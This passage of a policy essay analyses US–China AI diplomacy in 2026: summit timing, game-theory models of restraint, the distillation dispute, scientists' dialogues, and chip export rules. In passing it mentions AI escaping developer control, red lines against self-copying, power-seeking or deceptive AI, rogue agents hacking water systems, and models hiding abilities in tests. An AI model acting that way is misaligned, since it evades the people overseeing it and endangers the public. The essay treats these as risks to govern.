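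Neither man was speaking about AI in particular. The clearest example of delay concerns weapons for Taiwan. In AsiaOne's *Trump and Xi's 'stalemate' summit was a glitzy gift to China* (2026), Jeremy Chan of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that frequent meetings between the leaders help China put off unwelcome American steps such as arms sales. When Harding wrote in September, a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion.

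The charge is weaker on AI. For China to gain time, the United States would have to hold back measures it would otherwise take, and it did not do so on chips. A new restriction took effect the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Olsen (2026), in *Trump and Xi size each other up*, judged that delay serves America for now. Which side delay helps depends on how fast Chinese companies can replace American chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If it can, a quiet year of summits will have suited China; otherwise, the United States will have kept its lead with little harm to diplomacy.

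Chinese commentators accuse the United States of the same tactic. According to Asia Times, a Global Times commentary in July argued that Washington no longer expects to defeat China in one blow and is trying to prolong its advantage. Others attributed the American offer of AI talks to fear of losing, but the columnist Chen Xia thought Trump wanted a calm few months before the midterm elections. Chen predicted that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and that the US policy of containing China would become more obvious after the elections.

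The chip restriction came two weeks after the vote, though a scandal at Nvidia that month had also pushed the administration to close loopholes. The suspicion of containment has some basis in American politicians' proposals. In 2025 Moolenaar proposed holding China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*.

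### Restraint as a game

The skeptics' best argument holds even if both sides negotiate in good faith. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries fight when both would do better to settle. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting can fail because at least one of them would later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

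A simple game shows when AI would cause the same trouble. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their most advanced AI work or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and represent how much each outcome is worth to each country, with the American payoff first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
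| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best when both restrain, but a government that restrains alone gets nothing. Suppose China restrains with probability p. Restraint gives the United States 4 if China also restrains and 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth 4p on average. Racing gives the United States 3 if China restrains and 2 if China races, so it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing only when p is at least 2/3. If an American president puts the chance at 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. He will race, although he would prefer that both countries held back, and Xi may be making the same calculation about him.

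Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. It is a problem of trust, and anything that raises p above two thirds solves it.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dominate the other country for decades. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p ≥ 2 + 3p, which means p ≥ 2, and no probability is greater than 1. Even an American president who was certain of Chinese restraint would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Fearon's strict version of the commitment problem, in which both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and still can't make a deal hold.

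Much of the disagreement about the AI talks is about whether that number is closer to 3 or to 5. Trump said of AI in July that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", which suggests 5 or more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness, and asked the government to help with international coordination. Someone who expects an AI system built in a hurry to escape its makers' control would choose a low number, because the winner would suffer too. So talks about risk could help even if they ended without a promise, as long as they changed a government's estimate of what winning is worth.

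Rivals who face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can often cooperate, because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. Fearon points out that this doesn't help the gunslingers, since a man who is shot in the back can't punish the shooter later. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes this argument further, arguing that as one state nears superintelligence, its rivals might attack first because they could not trust any deal.

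Fearon, however, thought the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of workable deals than eliminates it. He noted that even in July 1914, Europe's leaders did not think this advantage made every settlement worthless. If AI is similar, a general slowdown may be unachievable while smaller bargains remain possible.

Verification reduces the time a cheat can spend alone in the lead. Suppose racing alone still yields 5, but inspectors have an even chance of catching a secret racer early enough for the other country to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. Cheating on a restrained rival then yields 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from mutual restraint, and the victim can expect 1 instead of 0. Restraint is again the better choice if the other side is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint. If the inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, that threshold falls to about one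 in ten.

Penalties can have a similar effect. If sanctions took 2 points from a government that raced, racing alone would be worth 3 and racing together 0, so restraint would never be the worse choice. But the United States and China are the only powers able to impose such a penalty on each other, and each would want proof first. Satellites could photograph missile silos during the Cold War, while training a dangerous model looks much like any other computing from outside a data center. None of the presidents' published agreements on AI provides for inspection.

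### Cheap talk and costly signals

Even in the stag hunt, the presidents would learn nothing by telling each other that they mean to hold back. A government planning to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 3 instead of 2, so it would make the same promise. Robert Aumann made this point about a game with the same structure in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). Economists call such statements cheap talk because making them doesn't change the payoffs and nobody can enforce them.

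Fearon gives an example from the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

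A costly signal is an act that a side would find too damaging to take unless it meant to follow through. Examples would be opening a data center to foreign inspectors or holding back a finished model while a rival's was on sale. A public promise carries some risk if people at home would punish a leader for breaking it. Xi gave up almost nothing by breaking protocol to greet Trump at Shenzhen airport, though Trump called it "a big win" before the meetings had begun.

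### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on useful answers collected from a stronger one. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does. It is legal and common worldwide, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones.

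Americans complain of covert copying on a huge scale. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had linked Moonshot, a Beijing company, to more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models, in an effort that used hundreds of fraudulent accounts, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. In April a House committee advanced a bill to sanction companies that covertly copy models, and the next day Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued the White House memo on Chinese copying, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) recounts. In July Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its own Kimi K3, and Bessent threatened sanctions.

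Sixteen days before the Washington summit, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

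Moonshot responded to the American distillation accusations by saying that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The foreign ministry credited Chinese self-reliance. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for it, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The commerce ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies distill Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. Analysts at Fudan University see the accusations as a new round of technology controls driven by American unease about China's progress.

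Reuters' documents leave little doubt that Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American models. The charge against Moonshot is harder for outsiders to judge because the evidence is presumably in Anthropic's account records and in intelligence files. People close to the matter also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said engineering, data and model design had also contributed.

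The dispute damages trust partly because the two governments have already failed to solve the verification problem it raises. A distiller's query can look like a paying customer's. American officials who believe Beijing knew about the copying and denied it will expect it to do the same if it breaks a promise about AI safety. Chinese officials hear each accusation together with a threat of sanctions, so they have reason to suspect that an American proposal on AI risk serves the same end. The two sides discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but by the American account they made no concrete commitments.

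The competition also hinders practical cooperation. Bessent hopes the governments will compare methods for testing advanced models. But OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, VOA reported. A company that has faced this will hesitate to let anyone show Chinese officials how its strongest models behave in tests.

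American hawks who say that China depends on copying can't easily also argue against restraint on the grounds that a pause would let China win the race. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Bessent said in September. If so, an American pause would leave Chinese companies with no better models to copy. They might catch up, ending the American lead, but they would struggle to pull ahead.

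### Warning each other while racing

Advocates of dialogue reply that some cooperation doesn't require either side to slow down. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, said in November that China's Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). Before the Washington summit, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs had led 26 House Democrats in urging AI diplomacy with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

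Suppose a Chinese company loses control of its AI agents and they begin breaking into American water systems. If the Chinese government says nothing, American officials may take the break-ins for a state attack and retaliate. A warning would embarrass China but might spare it the retaliation, and it would give the Americans time to protect the water supply. Both countries gain from the warning whether or not they are racing, so neither has to be two-thirds sure of the other's restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to tell each other at once about an accidental nuclear detonation, and they kept adding warheads for years afterward.

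The argument works best for accidents that a government knows about, can't hide and doesn't want to exploit. It is weaker if a warning would reveal a secret capability, or if officials think they can fix the problem before anyone notices. The other side may also doubt the warning, because a government that had attacked on purpose would call it an accident too. American agencies that think China covered up distillation may not believe it in the first hour of a crisis, when the warning would matter most.

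Nor would warnings slow the development of more powerful systems, and that makes them acceptable to people who reject limits, Trump among them.

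## The case that researchers' ties matter more than summits

American experts proposed sharing warnings about AI accidents more than two years before Bessent took the idea to New York. In January 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* recommended that the two governments share information about AI incidents and near-misses, and that they make human control over nuclear weapons an early goal. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over those weapons in Lima that November. Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

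People who think researchers' ties matter more than summits believe that specialists in the two countries usually agree first on what could go wrong with AI and what might help, and that presidents approve some of these ideas later, when the politics allow. If this view is right, a government that wants safer AI should worry less about the next summit than about whether its scientists can still meet their counterparts.

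### How an expert's idea reaches a president

Peter Haas set out the theory behind this view in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and recognised authority on the knowledge relevant to its policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes problems in that field, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Haas argued that governments turn to these experts when uncertain, because they can't tell where their country's interest lies without understanding the problem. If experts in several countries give compatible advice, their governments may come to want compatible policies without much bargaining.

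No president can tell without expert advice whether a new AI model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If an American official and a Chinese official each ask a biologist trained in the same methods, they will probably hear similar answers. They can then argue about remedies instead of suspecting each other of inventing the danger.

The experts have to go home and persuade colleagues who trust them, and some of those colleagues must have access to officials. A leader must then have some reason to act. In slides on US–China nuclear talks, the Harvard nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn (2025) wrote that unofficial meetings can develop ideas that governments are free to accept or reject, but that officials on both sides need "political cover" from the top before they can negotiate. So even a supporter of unofficial talks concedes that leaders control the final step. Supporters of these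 talks and people who credit the presidents disagree about where the content of an agreement comes from.

### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

The usual example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Its logic is that if one country builds a shield, the other builds more missiles to get through it. A shield also makes striking first more tempting in a crisis, because the shield can stop the few missiles that survive a first strike more easily than a full attack.

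Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces this kind of reasoning to American physicists and strategists of the late 1950s, several of whom later worked for the Kennedy administration. In Adler's account, this community formed first in the United States, and its members had to spread their ideas abroad. Those ideas reached the Soviet Union partly through the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in Nova Scotia in 1957.

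Soviet leaders took years to accept limits on missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, argued against such defences. The Soviet participants were unconvinced. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin angrily rejected it. Five years later Leonid Brezhnev and Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences.

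Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives scientists much of the credit for the change. Scientists such as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, repeatedly heard the American case at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. They came to accept it and had the standing to repeat it to Soviet leaders. Glassboro fits this account well, since McNamara could not persuade Kosygin in one day to accept an idea that Soviet experts were still absorbing.

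The Soviet Union also had a simpler reason to want limits. Its shield around Moscow worked poorly, and a treaty would stop an American one that might work better. In June 1968, three days after the US Senate backed money for the American shield, the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made a related objection to idea-based histories of the late Cold War in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), arguing that new thinking won in Moscow largely because economic decline had made the old policies too expensive. Evangelista also recognised that scientists needed a receptive leader, and Mikhail Gorbachev was far more receptive than Brezhnev.

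Both explanations are probably partly right. The American shield gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a deal, and the scientists had given them an argument for seeing limits on their own defences as a gain. The scientists made a real contribution, though a smaller one than the magazine Noema suggests. Its article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on the ABM Treaty, the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and presents a newer series of meetings on AI as a similar effort.

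### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists launched that series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao taught at Princeton before moving to China in 2004, and Zhang spent years at Microsoft, so each had the ties in both countries that the theory requires. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and takes no money from AI companies, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

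Each meeting ends with a signed statement. The Chinese totals below include only people based in China who are listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The London names come from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Signatories based in China | Signatories based in the US | Main proposals |
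|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 4, including Yao and Zhang | Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song and others | Coordinated research and rules to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 13, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the head of Zhipu AI | Russell, Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others | Red lines: no AI that copies or improves itself unaided, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
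| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 11, including Fu and Xue Lan of Tsinghua | Russell, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and others | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 15, including two from a state telecoms research institute | Russell, Bowman, Dan Hendrycks and others | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
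| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Yao, Zhang and others | Russell and others | Testing before release, limits on access to models with strong hacking ability, screening of DNA orders |

The scientists have had good access in China. On the second day in Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads who, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, "expressed enthusiasm". They met senior officials again in Shanghai. The organisers describe no comparable session with senior American officials, which is a serious gap if the aim is to influence both governments.

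Some Chinese texts later resembled the red lines. In May 2024 Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the red lines in Beijing, promised at a summit in Seoul to define levels of risk it would treat as intolerable. That September, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists among future risks AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from people. But Western safety researchers had written about all these dangers for years, so the Chinese drafters could easily have found them elsewhere.

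The Geneva session of May 2024 counts against the theory. Two months earlier, Chinese officials had applauded the red lines, several of which concern AI escaping its developers' control. But four people who attended the Geneva session told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The officials who heard the scientists may not have been the ones who went to Geneva, but their applause had no visible effect on the talks.

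In London the scientists shifted their focus from runaway AI to people who misuse AI. They predicted that within a year, groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of a state. They asked governments and developers to agree on legally binding thresholds for an AI system's hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and they gave the United States and China "a particular responsibility for coordination". Tsinghua's AI institute, AIR, published the statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In the official Chinese translation, the English request that states commit to prevention becomes a request that they commit to working on it together.

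Bessent's list of threats for the talks that September was nearly the same as the one in IDAIS's London statement, and in November he added testing before release to the agenda. No other IDAIS statement has matched American policy so closely. But models such as Mythos had alarmed both governments directly that year, so the scientists and the officials may simply have been reacting to the same systems.

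Some of the same people also meet in Singapore, which has brought AI scientists from many countries together to agree on research priorities, first for *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) and again in May 2026. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, appears in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) alongside a participant from the Chinese company Huawei. Repeated contact like this may matter more than any single statement, but its influence is the hardest to trace.

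### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks and the Lima statement

The longest-running unofficial talks on AI and national security began with a conversation at a Beijing forum in July 2019. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that someone from Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries should discuss the subject. The first round took place that October. Fu Ying led the Chinese team and John Allen, a retired American general and then president of Brookings, led the American one, the South China Morning Post reported. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

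Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how they met in neutral countries with money from two foundations. They published nothing for the first few years. Early on, each team sent the other memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, explained at the Brookings event that each country has a reason to cut corners if it thinks the other doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead anyway. In the game between racing and restraint, the memos could raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other would be careful, at least among the people who read them.

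The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident during a conflict, and deliberately left it unclear which country was at fault. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Schneider found that the choice of scenarios itself showed which accidents each team feared most.

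According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a Pentagon official under Biden who later led the American team, was more careful, saying that human control of nuclear launches had emerged as a point of agreement in the talks and that the presidents then endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, traced the progress to the publication of their shared glossary.

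Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates. The teams published the glossary in August 2024, three months before Lima, but by then officials had been negotiating for most of a year or longer. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser and is the best-placed witness on the American side, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the negotiations took more than a year in total. He describes two political obstacles, which experts could do little about. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would separate China from a partner.

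The American government did not need the idea either, because it had already promised in its 2022 nuclear strategy to keep a human in the loop, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out. Before the Woodside summit in 2023, experts were telling reporters that this could be a key point of agreement, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The change came from China, which, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), had never made such a statement before the Lima meeting.

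If the unofficial talks helped, they most likely did so by making the principle familiar to people around the Chinese government before American diplomats asked for it. Fu's career makes this plausible. But neither Kahl nor Brookings explains how the idea got from the talks to Xi's staff, so the claim rests on the order of events.

The incident channel has a similar history. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao proposed better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Both subjects were on the official agenda by November. Again, experts raised the subjects first, but nobody has shown that they influenced the officials.

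### Meetings with officials in the room

Semi-official talks should help experts' ideas reach governments, since both groups attend. But at the talks held in Beijing on 25 August 2026, the leaders were setting the experts' agenda, because both sides spoke of carrying out what the two presidents had already agreed. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted about 40 participants. Beijing Review's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that they called for cooperation on AI, along with areas such as healthcare and food security. The Americans there came mainly from business and foreign policy.

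Liu Haixing, the head of the same party department, spoke at a US–China political dialogue on 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen summit. Xinhua's report on it, *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The unofficial digital-economy talks of October 2025, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations co-hosted, did cover semiconductors, which the official AI dialogue has so far left to other negotiators.

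### Candour, influence and secrets

Sceptics doubt that Chinese scientists can speak freely, since most work for state universities or institutes. There was a hint of this at the Brookings event in January 2025, when a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared and nobody wanted to answer first. Schneider eventually said that the United States had published its policies on military AI and the American team was still waiting for Chinese equivalents. But Chinese participants do disagree in public about the science. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to AI with general, human-level abilities, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe they will.

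Soviet scientists were not free to speak either. Millionshchikov could carry an argument to the leadership because it trusted him, and a dissident with the same opinions could not have done so. But closeness to the state also makes it hard for an American to tell whether a Chinese colleague who agrees is convinced or is following instructions.

Critics say the Americans in the unofficial talks lack influence. Kahl served under Biden, and Ryan Hass, who runs the Brookings China center, served under Barack Obama, which is unlikely to recommend them to a president who calls AI guardrails a conspiracy. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, a former official who takes part in the talks, conceded that unofficial talks can never claim more access than official ones. But he said they allow more time, since serving officials can't spend 100 hours on one subject, and they let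 governments disown any idea they dislike. Hass added that the official Geneva session of 2024 had been "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

That is a good argument for having experts prepare the next official session, though it is unclear who in Trump's circle would read their work. Still, the unofficial talks have continued through two changes of president.

Exchange need not give away know-how, which is the last worry about it. Red lines and glossaries are public, so they reveal little, and the copying that American officials complain about went through ordinary accounts on commercial AI services and did not require a conference. The United States has even deliberately shared safety methods with a rival. In 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons,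 partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit its own.

Scientists can explain the lock on a bomb without explaining how the bomb works. AI tests are harder to separate from what they test, because a good test of whether a model can help design a virus contains questions and answers that an attacker would want. Scientists could still compare how they choose questions, score answers and check that a model isn't hiding its abilities, without sharing the questions themselves.

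## What leaders' meetings have changed in national AI policy

If the presidents drive the AI talks, their meetings should affect what each government does at home, such as which chips American companies may sell, what AI developers must report and how freely China exports the metals that American factories need. Some of these policies changed within days of a summit, but the presidents have met so often that the timing alone proves little. Counting the Miami meeting planned for December, a measure issued on a random day in 2026 has about an even chance of falling within four weeks of a Trump–Xi meeting, and every day from 26 August to the end of the year falls within that range.

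Showing that a leaders' meeting changed a policy takes more evidence than timing. It helps if officials cited the meeting as the reason, though they sometimes flatter a leader or hide a concession. It also matters whether the change was likely without the meeting, which is usually the hardest to judge.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Trade talks and lobbying explain the Trump administration's 2025 reversal on Nvidia's H20 chip well enough without a summit. American companies have needed a government licence to sell their best AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, designed the weaker H20 to stay below the limit. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20 too, but in July it promised Nvidia the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of a deal over Chinese magnets, which trade negotiators had worked out in Geneva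 and London. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also visited Trump a few days before the reversal. Trump and Xi had spoken by phone in June but had not met since 2019.

The case that a summit influenced policy is somewhat stronger for the H200, a much more powerful chip. On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after the Busan meeting, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. He added that he had told Xi, who had responded positively. But Nvidia had been pressing for such sales for months, and Trump had already arranged a 15% cut of H20 revenue in August. His officials disagreed about which security safeguards to attach, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*. The Busan meeting may have made the sale easier to announce, but there is little evidence that it caused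 the decision.

### The affiliates rule

The US government's Entity List names foreign companies, including Huawei and several Chinese AI developers, that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. Until September 2025, a listed company could often get around the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another is also restricted, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

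Ten days later China announced broad export controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software from 1 November, according to Townhall's *White House Says Trump-Xi Talks Will Proceed Amid Escalating Trade Tensions* (2025). He met Xi in Busan on 30 October, and the same day Bessent said on Fox Business that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year. The law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) remarked that the announcement had not come from the agency that issued the rule.

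Lawyers describe the suspension as a swap for China's suspension of its rare-earth restrictions, as in Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The legal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), doesn't give China or the meeting as a reason and says only that the bureau will keep evaluating American security and foreign policy interests. This omission is not strong evidence against a swap, since an agency that had just called a rule necessary for security would be unlikely to write that it was suspending the rule in exchange for access to rare earths.

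The bureau was very unlikely to suspend a month-old rule without outside pressure, which came from China's control of rare earths. A senior official told The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Hindustan Times republished, that the administration had at one point received a warning that every American car plant could close within two or three months without more Chinese magnets. Bessent and He Lifeng had already agreed on the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur the weekend before Busan. The two governments probably needed a deal more than a summit, but the summit and the tariff deadline two days later gave both teams a reason to finish that week.

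The suspension was due to end automatically on 10 November 2026. On 24 September, the day of the White House talks, Bessent announced that the trade truce would run until 10 January 2027. On 5 November, the bureau extended the suspension to the same date and gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation with China, but they have now traded this one twice.

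The Beijing summit of May 2026 came between these two deals and had no comparable effect. In *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that the summit showed how little progress the countries had made on AI and export controls.

### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips may be able to rent them. Engineers in Shanghai might, for example, use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. American controls mostly covered chip shipments, which left this route open.

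The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed also need authorisation if a data centre starts using them this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need licences too, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. BIS will judge data centre applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a complete ban.

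The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Its history suggests that the administration did not write it for the summit, despite the timing. According to Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent had pushed for months for action on Chinese access to American chips, but Trump's courtship of Xi and advisers wary of commercial warfare slowed it down. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also wanted tighter limits than Lutnick did.

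The quarrel became public over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that four agencies had wanted it on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Trump defended Lutnick but largely confirmed the complaint. He said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because it could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. As he left for Asia on 16 November, Trump also said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

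His administration released the data-centre rule the same day. BIS, part of Lutnick's department, said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

A scandal at Nvidia had made further delay hard to defend. Huang had just resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. On the day the rule was released, technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion in market value. Blaze Media's *Embattled Commerce Secretary Lutnick joins Trump on trip to China* (2026) quotes a different reason from BIS, that cloud computing had made it easier to use American chips from abroad. Both explanations are more convincing than the summit. Most likely, the summit was a reason to wait, but the scandal outweighed it.

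The rule could still be useful in Shenzhen. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent was signalling he would not give up chip limits to win cooperation on AI risks. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but neither the Chinese readout of the meeting nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The blow-up Trump had feared did not happen that week. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taiwan thought the Chinese government would rather keep a low profile and wait for the next American move.

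### The White House accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, five days after his talks with Xi in Washington, Trump signed a one-page accord on AI safety with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The accord asks each company to take four steps. In early December the White House and the companies set target dates for these steps, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

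| Step | Target date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including for hacking and for biological and chemical threats | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
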